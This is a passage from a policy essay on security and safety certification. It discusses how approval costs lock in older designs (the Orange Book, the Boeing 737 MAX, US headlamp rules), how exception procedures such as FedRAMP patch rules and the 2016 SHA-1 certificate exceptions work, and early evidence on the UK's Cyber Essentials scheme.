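The Gujarat design deals with testers who have a reason not to find fault. It would suit website seals and SOC 2 reports fairly well, and perhaps AI evaluations too, since developers largely set the evaluators' terms at present. It would be harder to apply to security evaluation. Repeating a pollution reading takes one visit and produces a number, while repeating a Common Criteria evaluation could take months and end in an honest disagreement. Few laboratories have the skill to test smartcard chips, which also limits how much random assignment can help.

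A certification body could use a cheaper back-check modelled on BuggyCart. It could send laboratories products with planted flaws, without telling them which products these were, and stop using laboratories that missed too many of the flaws. This would catch incompetent laboratories as well as lenient ones.

The remedy does much less about narrow tests. Gujarat's inspectors measured the same pollutants as the auditors, so they would not have noticed one that nobody had listed. A second laboratory that ran the same checks on Infineon's key generation would have agreed with the first, whoever paid it. Assigned testers could help with the network camera if they could also choose what to examine, because the maker could then no longer leave out the network connection. With ROCA and EUCLEAK, the flawed code was already inside the boundary, and the people who found the flaws worked outside the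 certification process and chose their own methods. A certification body can pay for more work of that kind, but it cannot use planted flaws to check whether a laboratory would find a new kind of flaw, because nobody yet knows what to plant.

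## Approval costs that keep old designs on the market

Even a strict and honest laboratory can help keep a weak design on sale if its approval costs too much. Most of the cost is fixed, because the maker pays for the tests and paperwork once, however many units it sells. A company that has already paid can keep selling its approved design, or alter it through a shorter and cheaper process, while a new design has to go through full approval.

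Grandfathering widens the gap by holding existing designs to older, easier rules than new designs. Regulators usually have a good reason to allow this, because if every rule change grounded all older aircraft, airlines would have nothing to fly, and regulators would hesitate to improve the rules at all. But it also lets a company avoid the new rules by keeping its old design.

### A safer pump that stays on the drawing board

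Suppose a company sells an approved infusion pump and has designed a safer one that costs the same to make. Hospitals would pay $20 more for it. Full approval of the new pump costs $3 million, while amending the old pump's approval costs $200,000. The figures are invented.

| | Old pump, amended | New pump, full approval |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per pump before approval costs | $200 | $220 |
| Approval cost | $0.2 million | $3 million |
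| Total profit on 50,000 pumps | $9.8 million | $8 million |
| Total profit on 200,000 pumps | $39.8 million | $41 million |

The new pump has to earn back an extra $2.8 million at $20 a pump, so the company benefits from switching only above 140,000 sales. But each new pump may be worth much more than $20 to patients. If each one prevents $80 of harm, switching does more good than it costs above 35,000 sales. Between 35,000 and 140,000 sales, the company keeps selling the old pump even though society as a whole would be better off with the new one.

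If both pumps needed full approval, the $3 million would apply to each, and the company would choose the new one at any worthwhile sales volume. An established company's choice therefore depends on the difference between the two approval costs. A newcomer with the same safer pump must sell about 13,600 pumps to cover the full $3 million, while the established company covers the cost of its amendment by selling 1,000. Critics of AI licensing expect it to protect large developers for much the same reason.

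A regulator can help new designs without discouraging patches by making full approval cheaper or setting an end date for old approvals. Cheap amendments favor old designs, but they also let makers repair flaws quickly, so charging the full approval price for every change would be a bad remedy.

### The Orange Book's ladder

The US Defense Department published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983 to encourage the computer industry to adopt better designs. It sorted operating systems into classes. In the C classes, users decide who may read their files. From B1 upwards, the system enforces mandatory access control, which means it labels files by secrecy and stops programs from copying secret data into files that people without clearance can read, even if the user wants to allow it.

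| Class | What it added | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users log in and can restrict access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | A record of what each user did | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels and mandatory access control | 28 |
| B2 | A structured design, with checks for hidden ways to leak data | 6 |
| B3 | A security core kept separate from all other code | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical verification of the design | 4 |

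The counts come from Lipner, who reviewed drafts of the Orange Book. They include repeat evaluations of new versions and a few database and network products. A product that failed to reach C1 got a D rating.

The National Computer Security Center, part of the NSA, ran the evaluations. Its staff expected vendors to pass C2 with their existing systems, add labels to reach B1 (which staff nicknamed "training wheels"), and then start the serious work at B2 and above.

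Vendors did not pay for the evaluations, but they had to commit a lot of staff and time to them. According to Lipner, evaluators wanted extensive design documents even for C2 and B1, for which the Orange Book required little design documentation. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but were useless to the programmers.

Disputes over the wording caused longer delays. For instance, the text required controls over "named objects", and vendors and evaluators disagreed about whether a channel between two running programs counted as one. Marvin Schaefer, then the centre's chief scientist, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the centre treated such rulings like case law, that each took anywhere from weeks to years, and that they always seemed to create new requirements. Some evaluations took so long that the hardware became obsolete and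 the vendor dropped the project. Those that finished often covered a version several releases older than the one on sale.

Unusual designs had the most difficulty in evaluation. One vendor ran its security software on a dedicated computer that no user or outside program could reach, but the evaluators still insisted on internal barriers to protect that software from other programs on the same machine. Schaefer describes two systems that ran each user's work inside a separate simulated computer. They met the A1 requirements for design and verification but failed a C2 requirement because they could not tell apart several people sharing one simulated computer. Because the classes were all-or-nothing, both systems would have received D. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) criticized fixed bundles of requirements more generally for giving no credit to security features outside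 them. Businesses, for example, often cared more about preventing improper changes to their accounts than about keeping the accounts secret.

By 1990, Multics and SCOMP were the only general-purpose operating systems to have completed an evaluation at B2 or above. Both came from Honeywell and had grown out of earlier government-backed research. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system but gave it to a consulting company instead of marketing it. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system in 1990 because too few customers wanted it.

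Lipner attributes the shortage of approved products mainly to weak demand, while Schaefer blames the slow and unpredictable evaluations for driving vendors away. The two causes probably reinforced each other. Schaefer recalls that when the Air Force tried to require a B2 system, a procurement officer refused on the grounds that only Multics could qualify in time, which made the requirement anticompetitive. The government could not easily demand an approved product when so few existed, and without that demand other vendors had little reason to seek approval.

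The centre also made it easier for vendors to stay at the lower security ratings. A maintenance programme let them update C2 and B1 products without a complete re-evaluation, but during Schaefer's time the centre's staff could not agree on how to extend it to B2 and above, so updates were most expensive for the most secure products.

### "C2 by '92"

In 1987 a government committee required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". The requirement created the demand that the scheme had lacked, but that demand was for an Orange Book class meant as a starting point.

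Vendors completed between two and six evaluations a year from 1984 to 1993. They completed 17 in 1994, 11 in 1995, and 4, 6 and 3 in the next three years. Lipner thinks the policy worked in that it became hard for an agency to buy a commercial operating system without a C2 evaluation. However, the peak came two years after the date in the slogan, and the table behind these figures counts some products more than once.

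No vendor started a new system aimed at B2 or above after the change of emphasis. The policy alone does not explain this, since demand for such systems had been weak throughout the 1980s. But a vendor with a C2 certificate could now sell to the government without seeking a higher rating.

The abandoned systems were also probably not a better practice in the sense that lock-in requires. In a Navy experiment with email, a system built on the Orange Book's model of secrecy proved almost unusable. Designers could make such systems workable by exempting some programs from the rules, but the exemptions weakened the guarantee. According to Schaefer, even the centre's director and most of its office chiefs would not use the products it had approved. Schaefer still regrets, however, that the market offers nothing as well protected as Multics was.

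Lipner gives the scheme some credit. Most large vendors got C2 evaluations, and the features C2 required are now common, though vendors might have added them anyway. But he says research and engineering effort also went into "blind alleys", including mandatory controls and documents nobody needed. He concludes that the harm appears to outweigh the good.

The Orange Book's text was hard to correct. Schaefer's superiors would not reopen the wording after August 1983 because they wanted the whole Defense Department to adopt it as a standard. Staff therefore had to defend requirements they knew were flawed. By 1991 the National Research Council was calling the book "only an interim stage", but its committee still recommended building on the C2 and B1 requirements, partly because companies had already invested so much in meeting them.

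In the late 1990s, the Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book but at first kept much of its approach. Around the same time, people looking for flaws in commercial software were finding that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. In early 2014 NIAP, the American branch of the Common Criteria, stated that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. It kept evaluating operating systems but narrowed the work to tests of specified features. Its *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022) is a later version of the requirements it adopted in 2015.

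### The 737 MAX

Aircraft makers need a type certificate, the government's approval of a design. Boeing got one for the 737 in 1967. In March 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the 737 MAX, the twelfth model derived from the original, by amending that certificate. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people on board.

Under an amended certificate, parts of an aircraft may still have to meet rules newer than those of 1967. The FAA decided in 2012 that the 737 MAX was a significant change, so the affected parts had to meet current rules unless Boeing obtained an exception. One ground for an exception was that compliance would be impractical.

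*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how Boeing avoided installing a modern crew alerting system. Such systems show pilots what has failed and help them decide what to deal with first, and new airliners had generally carried one since 1982. In an internal presentation from June 2012, Boeing staff warned that complying with the alerting requirement would add considerable cost and schedule risk and significantly affect pilot training. They proposed arguing that the cost was out of proportion to the safety gain, and asked finance staff for help with "how to structure our cost story". The FAA accepted the argument. Some experts believe that such a system might have reduced the confusion in the cockpits of the two 737 MAX planes that crashed.

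Pilot training had an even stronger influence on the design. Airlines wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX after a short computer course, with no simulator time, and Boeing made this a design goal. In a December 2011 contract, it promised Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX delivered if pilots could not switch freely between the two models. By late 2019, Southwest had received, ordered or taken options on enough MAXs to bring the potential total to nearly $400 million.

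The 737 MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward and higher on the wing, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. According to notes from a 2013 meeting, if Boeing described MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". Boeing presented it as an addition to an existing system. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful in 2016, but the FAA staff who decided on training did not learn this until after the first crash.

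The FAA (2022) lists the faults in MCAS that it required Boeing to correct. The software relied on one sensor, could push the nose down repeatedly and had too much power over the aircraft's tail. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and called the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

### What the investigators blamed

The official reviews disagree about how much the amended certificate mattered. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, found that the FAA had followed the process for changed aircraft and that the process worked for separate changes. But in passages that the House committee quotes, the panel objected that the process did not adequately address the combined effect of many changes or how pilots would respond to them.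 Boeing had listed 201 significant differences from the previous model.

A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation asked experts whether a new type certificate would have led to closer scrutiny of the Boeing 737 MAX or made it safer, and all of them said no. Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says* reports that the committee also found that the FAA had followed its rules in allowing an amendment instead, though the committee had no mandate to investigate. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told senators that the committee's conclusion about a new certificate was "utterly incorrect", because the amendment had let Boeing leave out modern safety features.

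The experts are probably right about MCAS itself. It was new to the 737, so the old certificate did not exempt it from review, and a new certificate would not have made Boeing disclose its test results. The House committee staff blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and concealment, and the FAA's weak oversight. The engineer has a better case on the alerting system, which a new certificate would have required.

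The experts also took the aircraft's design as given, but Boeing might have built a different aircraft if keeping the old design had offered no advantages. It had been considering an all-new replacement for the 737 since 2005 but dropped the idea in 2011, when American Airlines was about to place a large order with Airbus. Updating the 737 saved development time and money as well as approval costs, and the investigation does not separate these savings. Airbus was also putting new engines on an older design, so updating an old aircraft need not lead to disaster. The clearest effect of the approval rules was to give Boeing a reason to make new equipment look like old equipment.

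After the crashes, Congress allowed the FAA to certify new airliners without a modern alerting system only until the end of 2022. Two further versions of the MAX missed that deadline, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add certain safety improvements to the whole MAX fleet. The exemption was reasonable for pilots who would otherwise have had to switch between different cockpits, but it also kept the 1960s arrangement in use for longer.

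### A headlamp that fitted neither test

American headlamps show that an old test can block a new design even where no agency has to approve the design. Carmakers in the United States certify their own cars to federal safety standards, so they face no approval queue or fee, but the cars still have to meet the standards as written.

Federal standard 108 was written for cars with a lower beam and an upper beam, each with a fixed shape. In the test, a technician mounts the lamp on a stand and measures its brightness at set points. The lower beam must stay dim where another driver's eyes would be, and the upper beam must be bright straight ahead. An adaptive headlamp uses a camera to find other vehicles and shades only the part of the beam that would dazzle their drivers, leaving the rest as bright as an upper beam. When a car is ahead, the lamp is too bright to pass as a lower beam and has a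 dark patch that is not allowed in an upper beam.

Drivers in Europe could buy cars with such lamps by about 2010. Toyota asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to allow them in 2013, and an engineering society published a suitable test in 2016. NHTSA proposed a rule in October 2018. In November 2021, Congress ordered the agency to finish the rule, and it did so in February 2022, almost nine years after Toyota's request.

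The 2022 rule lets carmakers fit adaptive headlamps but doesn't require them. The bright part of the beam has to meet upper-beam limits and the shaded part lower-beam limits. The car must also pass a track test, driving past light sensors that stand in for other vehicles. NHTSA had some reason for caution, because a lamp that fails to detect an oncoming car can blind the other driver. But its test differs from the European one, so carmakers could not simply enable the lamps they already sold abroad. Rivian was among the first to offer a compliant system, in 2024.

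This case meets most of the conditions for lock-in. The better lamp was on sale elsewhere and a manufacturer wanted to sell it in the United States, but the standard prevented it. The harm is hard to measure because crashes at night have many causes and American drivers could still use their upper beams on empty roads.

American headlamp rules are an earlier example of regulation keeping an old design in use. They long required sealed-beam headlamps, in which the bulb, reflector and lens form a single unit. This was sensible in 1940, when reflectors in other lamps tarnished quickly. European cars had replaceable halogen bulbs from the 1960s, but American rules did not allow them until 1983, after Ford requested the change.

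### The case for making new designs prove more

A new design has no record, which is a good reason to examine it more closely. If an aircraft has a chance p of a fatal crash on each flight, the chance of n flights without one is about exp(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after 30 million flights without a fatal crash, one can be fairly confident that the risk is below one in 10 million per flight. For a new aircraft with 100,000 safe flights, one can only claim that the risk is below about one in 33,000. No laboratory can run enough tests to make up the difference, so strict approval partly has to substitute for experience.

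Aviation has also become very safe under strict approval that allows grandfathering. MarketBeat's *Group finds aircraft approval process safe despite crashes* (2020) reports that deaths on US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal year 2019. Starting in 1996 exaggerates the decline, because two crashes killed 340 people that year, and the figures exclude the MAX crashes because they happened to foreign airlines. Better training and air traffic control must have contributed too. Still, these figures would be very unlikely if the system routinely kept dangerous old designs in the air.

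A good safety record applies only to the parts that have not changed. Decades of safe flights in earlier 737s were evidence about the wings and fuselage, but not about MCAS. The panel of regulators wanted the FAA to examine how changes work together across the whole aircraft, which would address this problem without making Boeing prove again that the wings were safe.

A long service record is also weaker evidence of security than of physical safety. A wing that has survived millions of flights will probably survive the next one, because it faces much the same stresses each time. Attackers, however, search for weak points in software, and what they learn about an old operating system works on every copy still in use. A system that has run for ten years without incident may be sound, or it may be that nobody capable has examined it yet.

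## How certification regimes handle exceptions

In 2007, users of OpenSSL's validated module had a patch available but no approved way to install it. An exception, meaning permission to depart from a requirement in a particular case, would have let them install it. Regimes differ considerably in who can grant exceptions, on what grounds and for how long. Officials who can grant them may still be reluctant to do so.

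### The official's side of the decision

Suppose an agency asks its security official to allow a patch that no laboratory has tested.

| | No harm follows | Harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| The official grants the exception | Nobody notices | Investigators find the official's signature on it |
| The official refuses | Nobody notices | People blame the attacker or the vendor, because the official followed the rule |

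Only one of these outcomes is bad for the official, and refusing avoids it. Let g be the chance of harm after an exception and r the chance after a refusal, and let B and b be the blame the official can expect in each case. An official who cares only about blame will grant the exception only if

g × B < r × b.

Suppose refusing an exception leaves the agency with a 30% chance of a break-in, while granting it leaves a 3% chance of equally serious harm. Granting the exception carries a tenth of the risk to the agency. The official will still refuse if harm after an exception would bring more than ten times as much blame as harm after a refusal.

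Auditors are in much the same position. They have done their job if they report a missing certificate, but may later have to defend a decision to accept a good explanation for it.

Certificates also protect buyers from blame. Ross Anderson wrote in *Assurance and Sustainability* that outside evaluation was supposed to make risks more transparent but "ended up acting as a liability shield", particularly in government and in regulated industries such as banking. A bank that has bought an evaluated product can tell a court that it did what was expected of it, even if the product was weak, but an official who signs an exception gives up that protection.

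Anderson was describing what he had seen in the industry, not reporting a measurement. Officials can resist the pressure shown in the table, and several of the bodies described below did grant exceptions, usually under a written procedure that spread the responsibility.

### The waiver power that Congress removed

US law once let the Secretary of Commerce waive compulsory FIPS standards. Under the repealed clause, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 40—Public Buildings, Property, and Works*, the Secretary could grant a written waiver if compliance would harm the mission of a computer system's operator, or would cost the operator a great deal without saving the government as much elsewhere. The Secretary could delegate this power to the heads of agencies, who could delegate it only to their chief information officers. The government had to notify Congress promptly of every waiver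 and publish the notice promptly in the Federal Register, its official journal.

The 2002 law on federal information security ended agencies' ability to waive mandatory Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS). NIST's *Compliance FAQs* states that any waiver language still in the standards is no longer valid. An agency may adopt stricter rules of its own, but they must contain everything in the compulsory standard, so it can add a better method but cannot use it in place of the required one.

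The old clause set no expiry date for waivers and did not mention cases where compliance makes a system less secure, although a broken encryption module could presumably count as harm to the mission. But after its repeal, nobody at an agency could lawfully excuse the agency from FIPS 140. Agencies had discretion only over enforcement, so they could install a patch, record the missing certificate as a deficiency and plan to correct it. Later programmes based their treatment of patches on this approach.

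### FedRAMP puts the patch first

In July 2022, a change in NIST's rules for exchanging keys made many validated cryptographic modules "historical", meaning their certificates had lapsed. FedRAMP, the federal approval programme for cloud services, told cloud providers what to do about each one in *Status of Crypto Modules in Historical Status* (2022).

- If the vendor had submitted a replacement for testing, the provider recorded the gap and waited.
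- If a replacement was still in development, the provider checked whether the old module had known exploits. If it had none, the provider sent a plan and a timeline to the official who approved the service. If it had one, the provider recorded an open risk and considered another module.
- If no replacement was coming, the provider had to plan a move to another module.

This was orderly, but it covered only the modules affected by that one rule change, and most of the harder cases needed an official's approval.

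Patches needed a faster process. FedRAMP's *Strengthening the Use of Cryptography to Secure Federal Cloud Systems* (2024) cited federal figures on flaws that attackers are known to have used. Attackers were using 42% of them on the day of disclosure, half within two days and 75% within 28 days. The figures exclude the many flaws that nobody ever exploits, but for those that attackers do exploit, even a month's wait for revalidation would usually be too long.

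The policy that followed, FedRAMP (2025), took effect on 16 January 2025. When a provider must choose between validated software and software patched for known flaws, FedRAMP generally prefers the patched software. Each provider must state whether it normally follows a module's update stream to get the latest patches or uses only validated versions. If a new version fixes a known flaw, the provider must install it promptly where feasible, even if that version has not been validated.

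Under that last rule, a provider can now fail its assessment for keeping a flawed module to preserve its certificate, and an assessor who accepts the patched version can cite a written policy to justify the decision.

FedRAMP also wanted to stop the validation rule from weakening security in other ways. Providers that stay on a validated module often have to keep old versions of compatible software, and those have flaws too. A provider might even leave data unencrypted to avoid having to find a validated module.

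Despite the preference for patches, a flawed module may be safer than its patched replacement if the provider has already blocked the ways to exploit the flaw, or if the new code may contain weaknesses that validation would find. FedRAMP strongly prefers algorithms that have passed NIST's known-answer tests, which a vendor can automate and run on every release. These tests are useful but can miss serious flaws, as they did when OpenSSL's broken Dual EC generator passed them several hundred times.

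Providers on the update stream must keep evidence that each new major version was submitted to NIST's validation programme within six months of release. The deadline applies only to submission, so if the validation queue takes a year, a major version could run for 18 months without a certificate. The policy does not define "major", so a vendor that called every release minor might never have to submit one.

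FedRAMP rewrote its rules in 2026. It now sorts cloud services into four classes, with requirements that rise from A to D, according to the law firm Crowell's *Time for a Change*. FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) sets a different rule for each class when a provider encrypts federal customer data.

| Class | Use of a validated module or its update stream |
|---|---|
| A and B | Optional ("may") |
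| C | Recommended ("should") |
| D | Compulsory ("must") |

These rules apply to existing providers from January 2027, with a grace period. FedRAMP has dropped the requirement for classes A and B, which goes well beyond an exception for patches. The agencies that buy these services are still subject to the 2002 law, so an agency that puts sensitive data on a class B service may have to explain the missing certificate to its auditors.

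The new rules on cryptographic modules do not include the six-month deadline. They do require the original module to have an active validation, so the effective time limit for class D is the certificate's expiry, normally after five years. This creates much less pressure to revalidate than a six-month deadline.

On 5 October 2026 FedRAMP added a note that an algorithm new to a module falls outside the update-stream allowance, because nobody has validated it there. The rule is generally sensible, since without it a vendor could validate a small module once and then add whatever it liked. But it could cause trouble if someone breaks an approved algorithm and the fix is to replace it with one new to the module. A class D provider would then be in the same position as OpenSSL's users in 2007.

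### Temporary deficiencies, substitutes and special conditions

CMMC, the Pentagon's certification programme for its contractors, treats a patched cryptographic module as a temporary deficiency. A contractor whose patch cancels the module's validation can still score the requirement as "implemented" under the Pentagon's scoring method if it has a clear plan to regain compliance, according to *Navigating Temporary Deficiencies in FIPS 140-3 Validation for Updates to SPAs* by Redspin, a firm that assesses contractors.

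A contractor that falls short at its assessment may get conditional status, but it then has 180 days to correct the problem, as the law firm Troutman (2025) notes. The programme's rules set no standard duration for a temporary deficiency. This difference makes sense because the contractor cannot speed up NIST's queue and might therefore miss a 180-day limit. But a contractor whose vendor never seeks revalidation could stay "temporarily" deficient for years unless an assessor objects.

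The payment card standard lets a business replace some requirements, such as forced password changes, with substitutes called compensating controls. A business can use one only if a legitimate technical or business reason keeps it from meeting the requirement as written, and its assessor reviews the substitute every year. Verizon's *The State of PCI DSS Compliance* found that 41.8% of organisations used at least one compensating control in 2017, 20.6% in 2018 and 30.1% in 2020.

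A third of applicants use the exception, so it is not rare. This could mean that the standard fits many businesses badly, or that assessors accept substitutes too readily because they want to keep their clients. Researchers would need the written justifications to tell which, and businesses do not publish them.

When the FAA finds that its safety rules do not adequately cover an aircraft because of a novel or unusual feature, it writes special conditions, which are extra requirements for that design. These must provide the same level of safety as the existing rules, and the FAA publishes them in the Federal Register. The maker then has to meet a new rule that fits its design, whereas Boeing was excused from an existing rule for the 737 MAX's alerting system.

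A suitable rule does not guarantee that anyone checks compliance well. In 2007 the FAA issued special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787, because its existing rules were written for older battery types. One condition required that the batteries not heat up uncontrollably. In January 2013 batteries failed on two 787s within ten days, one of them in a fire at Boston's airport, and the FAA grounded all US-registered 787s. In its report on the Boston fire, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit inside a battery cell, and the FAA for not identifying this flaw.

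### Late certificates for card terminals

Browser makers ran an unusually open exception procedure in 2016, when parts of the payment card industry missed a deadline to stop using an old form of cryptography.

The certificates in this case are files that prove a server's identity to a browser or another device. Companies called certificate authorities sign them, and browser makers decide which authorities to trust. An authority signs a hash of the file, and for years the usual hash function was SHA-1. Cryptographers had known since about 2004 that SHA-1 was weak. Starting in January 2016, industry rules barred authorities from issuing new SHA-1 certificates.

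Many card terminals in shops could not handle anything newer than SHA-1 certificates. In February the payment company Worldpay asked for new ones less than two weeks before it needed them, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, agreed to avoid disrupting payments. In July a second company, TSYS, gave equally short notice. Gervase Markham of Mozilla objected in *Application for SHA-1 Issuance* (2016) that browser makers seemed to be getting "bounced into saying Yes".

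The danger was a collision attack, in which an attacker creates two files with the same SHA-1 hash, gets an authority to sign the harmless one and copies the signature to the other, which could then be used to impersonate a website. The browser makers' procedure, which Google had drafted, was designed to make this very hard. Nick Lamb, a participant in Mozilla's public policy forum, explained the purpose of the procedure's main safeguards (Lamb (2016), in *SHA-1 exception First Data*).

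1. A named representative of the applicant answered questions in public, so an attacker could not stay anonymous.
2. The authority, not the applicant, prepared the certificate and published its exact contents before signing, so that anyone could look for unexplained data.
3. During a waiting period, cryptographers ran tools that detect signs of a collision attack. They could also ask for a small change to the file, which would ruin an attacker's preparations.
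4. Each request had to go through the whole laborious process, so an attacker, who would probably need many attempts, could make only a few.

The browser makers gave their decisions publicly, and the procedure did not allow the new certificates to last beyond 31 December 2016.

First Data, a payment processor, applied for a SHA-1 exception in late September through its certificate authority, Symantec. About 300,000 of its merchants, a quarter of the total, were not ready, and its existing certificates expired on 27 October. According to its answers in *SHA-1 exception request* (Coclin, 2016), it had postponed its own deadline from June to August and only then checked how many merchants were ready. Many were small businesses, and some had inherited their terminals and did not know who maintained them.

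First Data wanted certificates that lasted until March 2017, but Mozilla allowed them only until the end of December (Markham (2016), in *SHA-1 exception request*). Symantec pointed out that TSYS had received certificates lasting until February, but this had been an oversight. Symantec then suggested issuing the longer certificates and revoking them on 31 December. Ryan Sleevi of Google refused because revocation would not protect everyone and the browser makers had written the procedure to avoid this kind of bargaining (Sleevi (2016), in *SHA-1 exception request*).

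### What a firm refusal achieved

In October a Symantec employee had assured the forum that First Data would need no further extension, but in December First Data asked for one, until 9 February. It had already given merchants new terminals and repeatedly switched its servers to the newer certificates for short periods, so that outdated terminals stopped working and their owners noticed. In *Posted on behalf of customer* (Coclin, 2016), First Data reported that more than 90% of the devices were ready, compared with about 75% of merchants in the autumn.

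There is fairly good evidence that the outside deadline sped up the work, although some of those merchants would have upgraded anyway. First Data had moved its own deadline when merchants missed it, and most of these measures came after outsiders had set a date that the company could not move.

Mozilla refused the second request on 20 December. Markham argued that an extension would be unfair to companies that had done the work on time (Markham 2016, in *Posted on behalf of customer*), and doubted that merchants who had ignored months of warnings would all upgrade by February.

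First Data expected the refusal to leave about 10% of its merchants, roughly 120,000 on the October figures, unable to take card payments during the holidays. Rich Salz of Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, saw no added cryptographic risk in granting the request and called refusal "petulance and bullying". Salz had a point, since Markham had already accepted that a longer lifetime did not directly affect the risk of issuing a certificate. Researchers produced the first public SHA-1 collision in February 2017, which confirmed that retiring SHA-1 was right but did not justify choosing December over February. The exchange ended with the refusal, so it does not show how many merchants lost service.

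### When every customer is an exception

The web's certificate rules also show how an exception can become routine. A certificate authority that has issued certificates improperly must revoke them within 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault. In July 2024 one authority, DigiCert, found that it had left out an underscore in one of the checks it used to confirm that customers controlled their web addresses. It had to revoke all 83,267 affected certificates within 24 hours.

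According to its incident report, DigiCert at first rejected every request for more time (Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*). One customer then obtained a court order, and others warned of damage to critical infrastructure. DigiCert decided to allow delays in exceptional circumstances, but so many customers reported such circumstances that its staff could not review them all. It therefore gave everyone until the fifth day, although it thought most customers probably did not qualify.

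The team that decides which certificate authorities Google's Chrome browser trusts told DigiCert that the team could not grant exceptions and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks. It also said that the delay in revoking certificates would not by itself lead to enforcement, so it tolerated the exception without formally approving it. The team accepted that some customers had faced real difficulty, but it had already warned that delays were becoming "routine rather than exceptional". Another authority, Entrust, had revoked only 55% of 26,668 faulty certificates by 1 May 2024, according to Mozilla's summary of the case, although the rule required revocation within five days.

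Mozilla first tried to repair the exception. *Proposal for an Interim Policy to Address Delayed Revocation* (Wilson, 2024) suggested that a company officer should sign each request and that the authority should publish every request it granted. Websites that got a delay would afterwards receive only short-lived certificates, perhaps of 90 days. Mozilla opposed listing critical websites in advance because it expected too many to ask to be included.

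The rule that took effect in March 2025 was simpler and stricter, and required prompt revocation (Wilson (2025), in *Mozilla News*). While drafting it, Mozilla discussed making certificate authorities practise every year by revoking 30 randomly chosen certificates within five days (Wilson (2024), in *MRSP 3.0*). DigiCert thought most requests for exceptions arose because customers still replaced certificates by hand. Practice addresses that cause, since customers who can replace a certificate in minutes rarely need an exception.

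### What keeps an exception from becoming a loophole

| Procedure | Written reasons | Time limit | Public | Monitoring | Return to the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 requests, 2016 | Yes | 31 December 2016 | Yes | Browser makers and volunteers | Certificate expires |
| FedRAMP, 2025 | Yes | Six months to submit a major version | Partly | Assessors and agencies | Validation of major versions |
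| Defence contractors | Yes | None fixed | No | Assessors | Plan to regain validation |
| Card standard | Yes | Yearly review | No | Assessors | None |
| FAA special conditions | Yes | None | Yes | FAA | None |

Written reasons are the easiest part of an exception procedure, and every procedure in the table includes them. They protect the official as well as the public, because an official who recorded that waiting was riskier than patching has a defence if the patch goes wrong. They do little good if nobody has time to read them, as DigiCert found.

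A time limit works best if the exception ends automatically. A SHA-1 certificate stopped working on its expiry date, so First Data had to persuade the browser makers to act, and its request would fail if they did nothing. FedRAMP's six-month limit, by contrast, depends on an assessor asking for the evidence and being willing to object if it is missing.

Publicity lets outsiders check applicants' claims. First Data had stated that its test servers had used the newer certificates since November 2014, which would have given software suppliers plenty of time to adapt. Lamb checked this against First Data's notices to suppliers and public certificate records, and found no such certificate on the test server before June 2016. No browser maker had caught the discrepancy before granting the exception. But full publicity would be unwise while an agency is still running a module with a known flaw,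 because attackers would learn where to look. The regulator could then publish only the number and length of exceptions, and release the details once the flaw is gone.

Monitoring should cover the total number of exceptions as well as each case. One compensating control is evidence about one shop, but if 30% of businesses need them, the card industry's committee should find out which requirements those businesses cannot meet and why.

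Requiring a return to the standard is right for a patched module, which is meant to be validated eventually. It would be wrong for password storage with Argon2, which is better than what the standard requires, so the standard should change instead. The FAA has handled this kind of problem well at least once. For years it wrote special conditions for one aircraft design after another to protect electronic controls from strong radio signals. In 2007 it added the protection to its general rules, so new designs no longer needed those special conditions.

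## Evidence that certification improves security

Failures of certification are easier to document than successes, because a break-in that a required firewall prevents doesn't produce an incident report. Several studies of Cyber Essentials, a British government certification scheme that began in 2014, try to estimate the successes.

### What five basic controls can stop

Cyber Essentials requires firewalls, secure configuration, control over user accounts, protection against malware and prompt security updates. At the basic level, an organisation assesses itself and an assessor reviews the answers. At the Plus level, the assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. The certificate lasts a year, and some central government contracts require it. According to Anne W, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, officials chose these five controls after studying attacks on several large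 organisations and judging that at least one of them would have stopped each attack.

*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, tested the five controls on paper. The team drew 200 software and hardware flaws at random from 10,488 in the public CVE catalogue and examined the networks of four small firms, including a web developer and a hotel. Of the 200 flaws, 137 affected at least one firm. Two researchers independently judged whether the controls would have protected the firms from each one.

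In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) studied 45 breaches for which a security company gave them usable reports. They drew each breach as a tree of steps and marked which controls could have blocked each step.

| Study | Cases | Five controls enough | Other controls or a vendor's fix also needed | Five controls no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
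| Such and colleagues | 137 flaws | 95 (69%) | 40 (29%) | 2 (1%) |
| Badva and colleagues, earliest steps only | 45 breaches | 25 (56%) | 19 (42%) | 1 (2%) |
| Badva and colleagues, whole first phase | 45 breaches | 17 (38%) | 28 (62%) | 0 |

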